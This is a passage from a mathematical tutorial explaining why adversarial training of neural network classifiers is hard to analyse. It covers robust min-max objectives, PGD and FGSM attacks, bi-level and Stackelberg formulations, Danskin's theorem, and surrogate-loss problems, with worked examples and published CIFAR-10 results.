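# Why Robust Training of Neural Networks Is Hard to Analyse Mathematically

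## The robust training objective and how it is minimised in practice

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A neural network classifier maps an input, such as an image, to a label, using adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a small average loss over a set of labelled examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The resulting networks can be accurate but fragile. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 95.2% of unseen photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3.5% when they let an attacker change every colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

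Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Adversarial training includes them in the training process. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe it as the de facto approach to making models robust to input changes. However, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes a significant gap between the theory and practice of robust learning, especially in explaining when and why adversarial training works.

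### The objective

Write x for an input, y for its correct label, θ for all the weights together and ℓ(θ, x, y) for the loss. With n training examples, ordinary training solves

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

A perturbation δ is a change added to an input, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size of perturbation that the attacker may use. Size here means a norm. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, which lets every pixel move by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm, ordinary Euclidean length, is the usual alternative. Robust training replaces each example's loss by the worst loss within the budget:

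minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where the maximum runs over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

This average is the robust loss. Each example has its own perturbation, and for images there is often a further constraint. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), for example, requires the attacked pixels to stay within the valid range from 0 to 1. The inner problem is the attacker's maximisation with the weights held fixed, and the outer problem is the learner's minimisation over the weights. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this kind back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

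The objective is useful because a small value means that the average loss stays small under every allowed perturbation, including those that no known attack would find. But the maximum inside the average makes the objective harder to analyse. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) points out that it complicates even the question of whether a best classifier exists.

### Adversarial training step by step

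For a deep network nobody has an efficient way to solve the inner problem exactly, so practice substitutes an attack that does reasonably well. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack takes many smaller steps instead. Adversarial training with PGD goes as follows:

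1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Start each input at a random point within its budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move each coordinate by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a coordinate now lies further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the boundary. Repeat from step 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Hold the attacked inputs fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and take one ordinary training step.
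6. Go on to the next batch, and attack afresh with the new weights.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven attack steps of size 2. Each weight update therefore needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the update itself, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with forty steps of size 0.01.

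The results were good enough to make the method standard. The MNIST network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits and 89.3% accurate against the strongest attack tried on it. The CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack, but robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. The robust error is the share of inputs that some allowed perturbation causes the network to misclassify. Testing with particular attacks gives only a lower bound on this error, because other attacks might succeed where those failed. The CIFAR-10 network's robust error on the test photographs is therefore at least 54.2%.

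The choice of attack in training matters a great deal. When they trained the same network against FGSM, it classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked photographs correctly but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. The network had learned to handle the perturbations that FGSM produces, but its true robust loss had stayed high.

PGD is a better attack, but Robey stresses that it is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either. Mądry and colleagues defended PGD with experiments in which repeated random restarts reached similar losses. They defended the weight update in step 5 with Danskin's theorem, whose assumptions their networks do not quite meet.

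### Four kinds of function, and what they buy in a proof

A proof that training succeeds must use some property of the function that the learner minimises, and the standard theory relies mainly on four. The definitions below follow Weissmann (2026), *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, where f is the function and u and v are any two points.

- A function is *convex* if f(λu + (1−λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1−λ)f(v) for every λ between 0 and 1, so that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Example: u².
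- A function is *concave* if −f is convex. Example: −u².
- A function is *smooth* if it has a gradient everywhere and ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for some constant L, so that the gradient changes at a bounded rate. Example: u², with L = 2. The function |u| is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero.
- A function is *Lipschitz* if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ M‖u − v‖ for some constant M, so that the function itself changes at a bounded rate. Example: |u|, with M = 1. The function u² is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because it gets steeper without limit.

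A differentiable convex function f lies on or above all its tangents, which means that f(v) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v − u) for every u and v. If the gradient is zero at u, then f(v) ≥ f(u) for every v, so u is a global minimum. Similarly, a point where the gradient of a concave function is zero is a global maximum. If the loss were concave in the perturbation, an attack that could not increase the loss with any small allowed step would have found the worst case.

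Smoothness controls the individual step. For a smooth function,

f(v) ≤ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v − u) + (L/2)‖v − u‖²,

an inequality that textbooks call the descent lemma. Gradient descent moves from u to v = u − α∇f(u), where α is the step size. Putting this into the inequality shows that f falls by at least α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(u)‖². That amount is positive whenever α is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero, so anyone who knows L can fix the step size before training starts. Now add up the falls. Together they cannot exceed the distance from the starting value to the lowest value of f, so if f is bounded below, the squared gradients have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero. After K steps the smallest of them is at most a constant divided by K.

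That argument does not assume convexity, which is why it matters for neural networks. In *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) wrote that these two guarantees, steady improvement and convergence to a point where no first-order improvement is possible, gave researchers the confidence to run gradient descent on non-convex problems. They also wrote that no widely accepted tool existed for general non-convex min-max problems.

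When smoothness fails, a proof can still use the Lipschitz property, but gradient descent with a fixed step size may not converge. On |u|, starting at 0.1 with a step size of 0.3, the first step leads to −0.2 and the second back to 0.1. The iterates alternate between these two points forever, and the slope stays at 1 or −1. For a convex Lipschitz function, a weaker guarantee can be proved using subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch the graph from below. These exist even at a kink, and the Lipschitz property keeps their size to at most M. If D is the distance from the start to a minimiser and the step size is D/(M√(K+1)), the function's value at the average of the K+1 points visited is within MD/√(K+1) of the minimum. The step size therefore depends on how many steps are planned. According to the complexity tables in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*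 (Garrigos and Gower, 2023), cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many steps on a smooth convex function, and about a hundred times as many on a convex function that is only Lipschitz.

### The linear classifier

The inner problem can be solved exactly on paper for a linear classifier with the logistic loss. The classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight per coordinate of the input x, and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of the score w·x. Its margin on an example with label y is y w·x, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), falls as the margin grows.

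An attacker who wants the highest loss therefore wants the lowest margin. The perturbation changes the margin by y w·δ, a sum with one term per coordinate, and under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each term separately. The best choice moves coordinate j by ε against the sign of y wⱼ, a rule that *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) derives in the same way. Each coordinate then takes ε|wⱼ| off the margin, and together they take off ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The inner maximum is

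log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

For w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.3, the margin without an attack is 2 − 1 = 1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.313. The worst perturbation is (−0.3, +0.3). It moves the input to (0.7, 1.3), where the margin is 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1, which matches the formula's value of 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1. The loss rises to 0.644. The margin is still positive, so no perturbation allowed by ε = 0.3 can flip the prediction. The reduction in margin is a sum over coordinates, so a tiny change to each pixel can greatly reduce the margin for an image with thousands of pixels.

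Measuring the attack budget in a different norm changes which norm of w appears in the objective. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) shows that for any loss that is convex in the score and meets a mild continuity condition, the attacker need only compare the loss when the score is raised and when it is lowered by ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and the dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2. In the example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 would reduce the margin by only 0.3 × √5 ≈ 0.67. For losses that fall as the margin grows, such as the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, only the case that lowers the margin matters, and *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) derives the worst-case loss directly from Hölder's inequality.

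The inner problem is easy for a linear model with logistic loss because the loss depends on the perturbation δ only through the number w·δ, and either always rises or always falls as that number increases. The problem is not concave, although Robey lists linear models with convex losses as a trivial exception to the rule that the inner problem is non-concave. The loss is convex in δ, and maximising a convex function is hard in general.

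The outer problem is also fairly easy, because the robust loss is convex in the weights. This follows because −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁ is convex in w, and log(1 + exp(t)) is convex and increasing in t. But the loss is not smooth, because ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight passes through zero. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves smoothness for the ℓ∞ budget only within regions where no weight changes sign.

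That defect alone can slow training. Feng and Paudice proved that, for any ℓ∞ budget between 0 and 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, there is a dataset on which gradient descent fails to bring the robust loss below a fixed positive level in T steps, whatever constant step size it uses. The dataset is a single example, which a linear classifier can label correctly under every allowed perturbation. It has one large coordinate and a huge number of tiny ones, and that number grows with T. The weights on the tiny coordinates should be zero, but they keep overshooting it, like the iterates on |u| above, and their absolute values add up in ‖w‖₁. On any fixed dataset that is separable in this way, the robust loss does go to zero, roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. But no single convergence guarantee covers all such datasets, whereas ordinary logistic regression has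 one that does.

### What a hidden layer takes away

The closed form no longer holds once the model has even one hidden layer. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the score, computes |x|. At x = 0.1, with y = +1 and ε = 0.3, the slope is positive, so the linear rule moves the input down by the full ε to −0.2. The score there is 0.2, so the margin doubles instead of shrinking. The worst perturbation is −0.1, in the interior of the allowed interval, and the linear rule can never produce it because it always moves the input by the full ε. The rule works for a linear model because changing a coordinate moves the score in the same direction wherever the input lies, but in a network that direction depends on which hidden units are active, and the perturbation itself can change which ones are.

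For such a network, four properties of robust training prevent the standard proofs from applying. The problem is bi-level (its objective depends on the solution of a second optimisation problem), so a proof cannot assume that the objective's value and gradient are available. The robust loss is non-smooth, so the descent lemma cannot be used to show that gradient descent with a fixed step size drives the gradients to zero. The loss is non-convex in the weights, so a zero gradient does not imply a global minimum. It is also non-concave in the inputs, so an attack that reaches a local maximum may still have missed the worst perturbation.

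## Bi-level structure: the attack is recomputed for every setting of the weights

Nobody can evaluate the robust loss at a given setting of the weights without first finding the worst perturbations for those weights, and every weight update makes the old perturbations out of date. In general form, a bi-level problem is

minimise over θ: F(θ, δ*(θ)), where δ*(θ) maximises G(θ, δ) over the allowed δ.

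F depends on the learner's choice θ both directly and through the response δ*(θ). *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) writes the lower level as a minimisation, which only changes the sign of G.

A min-max problem is the special case of a bi-level problem in which G = F. It is easier than the general case, partly because all perturbations that maximise G then give the learner the same loss. In a general bi-level problem, the learner's loss F may depend on which maximiser the attacker picks, so the problem needs a rule for choosing one. The "optimistic" convention picks the maximiser with the lowest F. The robust training objective is a min-max problem, but practitioners who give the attacker a different loss from the learner are solving a general bi-level problem.

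In robust training, the learner fixes the weights and the attacker then responds to them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader and the attacker as follower. In a simultaneous game, by contrast, each player commits without seeing the other's choice. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the order in which the network and the attacker move. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) proved that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the network's weights are set first and the attacker responds. Their result covers networks of fixed width and depth whose hidden units compute max(0, ·) and whose weights stay within a bounded box. The equilibrium weights solve the robust training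 problem. If the same network and attacker move simultaneously, the game need not have a Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on continuity and boundedness, so it gives no method for finding the weights.

If an engineer attacks every training image once and then trains on this fixed augmented dataset, the perturbations do not change with θ, so training is ordinary single-level minimisation. The minimum of this loss can be far below the minimum of the robust loss but is never above it, because for every θ the worst perturbation gives at least as high a loss as the stored one.

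### Why the order of play matters

Let the learner choose θ and the attacker choose δ, both between −1 and 1, with loss f(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)². The learner minimises this squared distance and the attacker maximises it.

If the learner moves first, the attacker picks whichever endpoint is further from θ, and the loss is (1 + |θ|)². The learner's best choice is θ = 0, so the min-max value is 1. If the attacker moves first, the learner copies δ and the loss is 0, so the max-min value is 0. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, and minimax theorems, covered in a later section, give conditions under which the two are equal. Here they differ, so the simultaneous game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. At an equilibrium the learner would have to choose θ = δ, but the attacker could then raise the loss by changing δ.

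A fixed dataset corresponds to a fixed δ. With δ = 1, training leads to θ = 1, where the training loss is 0 but the robust loss is 4, its maximum.

Recomputing the attack does not help if each side plays its best response to the other's last move. From θ = 0.2, the attacker plays −1, the learner moves to −1, the attacker switches to 1, and the learner moves to 1. This cycle repeats forever and never reaches θ = 0. After each of the learner's moves, the loss on the current attack is 0, so training would appear to have succeeded, but the robust loss is still 4.

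The outcome depends on how far the learner moves between attacks. If it takes only one gradient step of size α, with α below ½, before the attacker responds again, θ moves towards 0 and then stays within 2α of it.

### Non-convergence for a linear classifier

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating best responses can fail in the same way for a linear classifier. In their model the label y is +1 or −1, feature i has mean yμᵢ, and the features are independent given the label. The learner minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so the attacker can cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. In each round the attacker adds −yε sign(wᵢ) to each feature i, which is the worst perturbation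 for the current weights, and the learner then trains to the optimum on the attacked data.

Consider a feature with μ = 0.01, a budget of 0.02 and a positive weight. The attack shifts the feature's mean from 0.01y to −0.01y. The mean now has the opposite sign from the label, so the learner gives the feature a negative weight. The next attack pushes the other way, moving the mean from 0.01y to 0.03y, and the learner's weight becomes positive again. In general, the first theorem shows that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its next weight is zero or negative, and if it has a negative weight, its next weight is zero or positive.

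Weights that keep changing sign could still converge by shrinking to zero. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for a family of distributions in which one robust feature equals the label with probability p, and many non-robust features have small positive means, each below half the budget. If the variances are bounded, and the number of non-robust features and the penalty λ are large enough, the learner keeps a substantial share of its weight on the non-robust features in every round, and the weight vector does not converge.

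Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all the non-robust features. The equilibrium attack shifts each of these features by its mean instead of by the full ε, so the feature averages zero under both labels and the learner gains nothing from using it. Once the feature's weight is zero, every perturbation of it is equally good for the attacker, so best-response play need not select the one that keeps the weight at zero. The attack rule −yε sign(wᵢ) leaves a zero-weight feature unchanged, which makes the feature informative again.

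The alternative, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training, is to substitute the closed-form attack into the loss and minimise the result over w. They proved that this procedure also gives zero weight to non-robust features. They compared the two procedures on synthetic data with one robust feature, correct 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features with mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.01, under an attack budget of 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack, while optimal adversarial training reached 70% on both.

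The first result is less surprising once the weak features are added up. The sum of all 2,000 has mean 20y and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a classifier that uses this sum is almost always correct. An attack that shifts each feature by 0.02 against the label moves the mean to −20y, which makes the same classifier wrong on almost every input.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, with a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps by the learner per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 80% with the substituted attack and 20% with alternation. The gap almost disappeared when the learner took one gradient step per attack. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by 10%, and three lowered it by almost 20%.

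The one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising, follows from the formulas. With δ = −yε sign(w) held fixed, the gradient of −y w·(x + δ) with respect to w is −yx + ε sign(w). Wherever no weight is zero, this is also the gradient of −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁, the expression with the attack substituted in. The two methods therefore take the same step, and they differ only when the learner keeps updating the weights against an outdated attack. The non-convergence theorem thus describes a more extreme procedure than standard adversarial training, which takes one step per attack.

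### The gradient of a bi-level objective

In general, a gradient that holds the attack fixed is not the gradient of the learner's objective. If the response δ*(θ) is differentiable, the chain rule gives

dF/dθ = ∇_θF(θ, δ*) + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δF(θ, δ*).

The derivative dδ*/dθ, known as the implicit gradient, measures how the attack changes when the weights change. When δ is unconstrained, ∇_δG = 0 at the attacker's best response, and differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives dδ*/dθ = −(∇²_δδG)⁻¹ ∇²_δθG. This formula requires G to have second derivatives and ∇²_δδG to be invertible. The tutorial by Zhang and colleagues ensures both by concentrating on problems where the lower level has strong curvature and exactly one solution, but an attack on a neural network generally has neither property.

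A small example shows how badly a learner can go wrong without the second term. Let F = (θ − δ)², and let the attacker maximise a different function, G = 2θδ − δ²/2, over all real δ. The slope of G in δ is 2θ − δ, so the attacker's response is δ* = 2θ. Substituting it gives F = θ², which is smallest at θ = 0.

At θ = 1 the attack is δ = 2. With the attack held fixed, the gradient is 2(θ − δ) = −2. The missing term is the product of dδ*/dθ = 2, the rate at which the attack moves, and ∇_δF = −2(θ − δ) = 2. This product is 4, so the true gradient is −2 + 4 = +2. Gradient descent with the attack held fixed therefore increases θ and moves away from the minimum. With step size α, each step multiplies θ by 1 + 2α, however small α is.

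The term is zero when both levels use the same loss and the attacker solves the inner problem exactly. If the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the budget, then ∇_δF = 0 there, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss. At the edge of an ℓ∞ budget, a coordinate at its limit usually has a nonzero gradient pointing outwards, but a small change in the weights leaves that coordinate where it is, so its dδ*/dθ is zero. Under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation can move along the surface of the ball, but the gradient is perpendicular to that movement, so their product is also zero.

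Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the weight update in adversarial training, gives the same result without differentiating δ*. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights, the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and only one perturbation maximises the loss, then the gradient of the robust loss equals the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed.

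Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that a nonzero gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction in which the robust loss falls. This fails when perturbations tie for worst. In the game with f = (θ − δ)² on [−1, 1]², the endpoints δ = 1 and δ = −1 are both worst cases at θ = 0, with gradients −2 and +2. A step against either gradient raises the robust loss, because θ = 0 is already the minimum. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes work from 2023 that raises this problem for adversarial training and addresses it by combining the gradients from several attacks.

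An inexact attack causes more trouble because it can give the wrong gradient. At θ = 0.5 in the same game, the worst perturbation is δ = −1 and the correct gradient is 3. An attack that climbs to the other endpoint, a local maximum, gives a gradient of −1, which moves θ in the wrong direction. An attack stuck at δ = 0.5, where the loss is flat in δ, gives a gradient of 0, so θ does not move. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that attacks can stall in this way, and its version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth networks still requires an optimal attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, and instead cites the method's good record in practice.

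Another response to inexact attacks is to treat the attack procedure itself as the follower. A K-step PGD attack is a definite function of the weights, and software can differentiate through all K steps. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) did this for language models in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*. Their attacker maximises a penalty on changes in the model's output, and the learner's loss depends on the perturbation only through that same penalty. The extra term from differentiating through the attack would therefore be zero if the attack were exact, and it matters only because they stop the attack after a few steps. Their method scored 32.8 on English–Vietnamese translation by the standard BLEU measure, against 31.6 for the best competing method. They aimed to improve accuracy on unaltered text, so these gains are not evidence about robustness.

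### Attacks that use the sign of the gradient

Fast-AT, a cheap form of adversarial training, attacks with one FGSM-style step of size α from a random perturbation δ₀. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, showed that this step exactly solves a simplified inner problem:

maximise over allowed δ: s·(δ − δ₀) − ‖δ − δ₀‖²/(2α), where s is the sign of the loss gradient at δ₀.

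This function is not the learner's loss, so Fast-AT addresses a bi-level problem that differs from the original min-max problem, and Danskin's theorem does not justify dropping the implicit-gradient term. The term disappears because each entry of s is normally +1 or −1 and does not change when the change in the weights is small enough, so the derivative of the attack is zero almost everywhere. The attack still depends on the weights, but it changes only in jumps, when an entry of s flips, and the derivative does not capture these jumps. Zhang and colleagues consider strong guarantees for gradient methods on this problem unlikely.

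Their own method, Fast-BAT, uses the gradient instead of its sign, so the attack varies continuously with the weights. They then add the implicit-gradient term to the update. This term is zero for coordinates at their limits, and they compute it for the others by assuming that the loss has no curvature in the input. Dropping that assumption changed robust accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points and made training about a third slower.

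They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, at budgets of 8 and 16 on the 255-step colour scale. The table gives the percentage of test photographs classified correctly with no attack, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, and under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. PGD-7 is ordinary adversarial training with seven attack steps.

| Training method | Budget | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
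|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 8 | 82.4 | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| Fast-BAT | 8 | 80.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 81.4 | 50.6 | 47.1 |
| Fast-AT | 16 | 44.2 | 21.8 | 12.5 |
| Fast-BAT | 16 | 68.2 | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| PGD-7 | 16 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 23.0 |

Fast-BAT was clearly more robust than Fast-AT, but it took 20.5 minutes to train, compared with 7.7 minutes for Fast-AT. PGD-7 took 121.5 minutes and was even more robust, although it omits the implicit-gradient term.

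It is unclear how much of Fast-BAT's gain comes from the extra term, because the method also starts its attack from a better point, found with a preliminary gradient step. When Zhang and colleagues started the attack from uniform random noise instead, accuracy at budget 16 fell to 43.4% without an attack and 21.3% under PGD, about the same as Fast-AT's. The step sizes in their experiments also give the extra term only around 1% of the weight that the chain rule assigns to it. Their convergence theorem, which says that the method approaches a stationary point or its neighbourhood, does not cover the algorithm they ran, because it assumes a smooth objective and a single step size for both terms.

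According to an appendix to the same paper, limits on the perturbation keep the term from vanishing even when the attacker and learner share a loss. But the paper's optimality conditions imply that the term is zero for an exact attack, because any coordinate held at a limit has zero derivative with respect to the weights, and the loss gradient is zero in every other coordinate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, also start from the bi-level view, but they focus on the attack and leave out the implicit gradient. They study the failure against PGD that Mądry and colleagues found in FGSM training, which can appear as a sudden collapse partway through training. They attribute it to the combination of alternating updates and a single large attack step. PGD training also alternates updates but did not collapse in their CIFAR-10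 comparison, which suggests that the weak attack is the main cause.

Their remedy mixes each image's current attack with the one from the previous pass through the data. The more confident the network is in the right label under the current attack, the more weight the older attack gets, so a failing attack loses influence. In one run, training with a one-step attack collapsed at the 16th pass, and switching to mixed attacks then restored robustness. The same kind of network classified 56.3% of photographs correctly under a ten-step PGD attack when trained with mixed attacks throughout, compared with 53.2% when trained with PGD.

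## Surrogate losses: the loss that is trained and the error that matters

A proof that adversarial training minimises the robust loss would not by itself show that the trained network makes few mistakes under attack. The number of such mistakes is the robust error. Gradient methods cannot minimise it directly, so training minimises a surrogate loss instead. The error is measured with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A small change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient of the 0-1 loss is usually zero. Where an answer changes, the loss jumps and has no gradient.

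Learning algorithms therefore minimise a surrogate loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network's answer is wrong, some other label has at least as much probability, so p is at most ½ and the cross-entropy is at least log 2 ≈ 0.693. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. In ordinary training, a low average cross-entropy thus guarantees a low error rate on the same examples. For instance, a network with an average cross-entropy of 0.07 misclassifies at most about 10% of them.

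### An attacker who maximises an upper bound

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this safety is lost when an attacker maximises the same surrogate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The aim of robust training is a low robust error, so the attacker should look for perturbations that cause errors.
2. In practice the attacker maximises a surrogate, which is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.
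3. Raising an upper bound on a quantity need not raise the quantity itself. The perturbation with the highest surrogate loss may cause no error, even when another allowed perturbation would.
4. A learner who trains on such perturbations may never see the harmful ones, so training need not reduce the robust error.

They conclude that the attacker and the learner should optimise different functions, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

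Suppose there are ten classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can bring about either of two outcomes. In the first, the network's probabilities are 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for the second class and 0.10 for each of the others. The answer is still right, but the cross-entropy is −log 0.11 = 2.21. In the second, the probabilities are 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for the second class and 0 for the rest. The answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only −log 0.49 = 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first outcome and misses the error.

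That example assumes that the attacker can produce both outcomes. An appendix to the paper gives a classifier for which this is true. It assigns an input (x₁, x₂) the three scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and predicts the label with the highest score. At the input (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first label is correct. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the correct label's score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the prediction stays correct, with a loss of 0.970. The diagonal perturbation (0.57, 0.57) changes the scores to 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which makes the prediction wrong but gives a lower loss of 0.920. The loss can be lower for the wrong prediction because cross-entropy depends on all the wrong labels together, whereas an error needs only one of them to score higher than the correct label.

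The first three premises are sound, but the conclusion that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" is too strong, because cross-entropy still bounds the robust error. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every perturbation, so the same holds for their maximums over the perturbation budget. The robust error is therefore at most the robust loss divided by log 2. If the highest cross-entropy that any allowed perturbation can cause on an input is below log 2 (about 0.693), no allowed perturbation causes an error on that input.

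This guarantee is of little use for the networks that people train in practice. It needs the exact maximum, which an attack such as PGD may not find, and it is informative only when the robust loss is small. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of at least 54.2%, so its robust loss was at least 0.38. At that level, a somewhat lower robust loss can go with a higher robust error. In testing, too, an attack that maximises cross-entropy may miss an error, even if it finds the exact maximum.

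### Attacking the margin instead

Robey and colleagues replace the attacker's objective with the negative margin, which for a wrong label j is the score of j minus the score of the correct label. They prove that if the largest negative margin over all wrong labels and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error. Otherwise, no adversarial example exists for that input. The attacker can therefore try to maximise the 0-1 loss itself, using a function that has gradients.

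Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works like this:

1. For each wrong label, run a PGD-style attack that climbs the negative margin of that label.
2. Compare the results and keep the perturbation with the largest negative margin.

The learner then takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation. If the attack is exact, this cross-entropy divided by log 2 is still an upper bound on the robust error, and it is at least as tight as the usual bound because the loss at one allowed perturbation cannot exceed the maximum. In the three-class example, the bound uses a loss of 0.920 instead of 0.970.

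The new formulation does not make the optimisation easier to analyse. The negative margin of a deep network is generally non-concave in the input, so gradient steps may miss its maximum too. BETA training also holds the attack fixed while updating the weights, which Danskin's theorem no longer justifies because the players now have different objectives. Robey and colleagues also mention a method by Mianjy and Arora in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. Its convergence proof is covered later, with the material on non-convexity.

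The experiments used CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network and a budget of 8. The table gives the percentage of test photographs classified correctly. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. "Best" is the network saved when it did best on held-out data, and "last" is the network at the end of training.

| Training attack, 10 steps | Network | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
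|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | best | 83.7 | 45.9 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| PGD | last | 83.2 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| BETA | best | 85.4 | 45.2 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| BETA | last | 85.3 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 44.1 |

The best networks trained with PGD and BETA were almost equally robust, with accuracies under APGD of 44.4% and 44.3% respectively. BETA's advantage appeared at the end of training, when the PGD-trained network had lost robustness (robust overfitting) and the BETA-trained one had not. The size of that advantage is uncertain because APGD, supposedly the stronger attack, found fewer errors than plain PGD on the last PGD-trained network. BETA training also takes much more computation because it runs one attack for each wrong label, or nine per photograph on CIFAR-10.

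On nine finished networks, among the most robust for CIFAR-10 on a public leaderboard, BETA's accuracy estimates differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and it ran about five times as fast. But one of AutoAttack's own components, which also targets wrong labels one at a time, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. Standard tests therefore already included much of the remedy. PGD training, which still maximises cross-entropy, produced networks about as robust as BETA's when training stopped at the right time. The attacker's objective is flawed, but these results do not show that the flaw makes trained networks much less robust.

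### Calibration and consistency

The objection to the attacker's objective applies only with three or more classes. With two classes, the usual losses have the form φ(y f(x)), where f(x) is the network's score and φ is non-increasing. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) notes that the highest loss within the budget then comes from the lowest margin y f(x), as it does for a linear classifier, so an attacker who maximises the loss also does the most to cause an error.

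A different problem remains even then. If the classes overlap or the labels are noisy, no classifier can bring the robust loss near zero, and the upper bound says little. The learner needs to know instead whether a classifier with nearly the lowest possible robust loss also has nearly the lowest possible robust error. Two properties make this precise:

- A surrogate is *consistent* for a data distribution if, for every sequence of classifiers whose robust loss approaches its lowest possible value, the robust error approaches its lowest possible value too. Without further qualification, "consistent" means consistent for every distribution.
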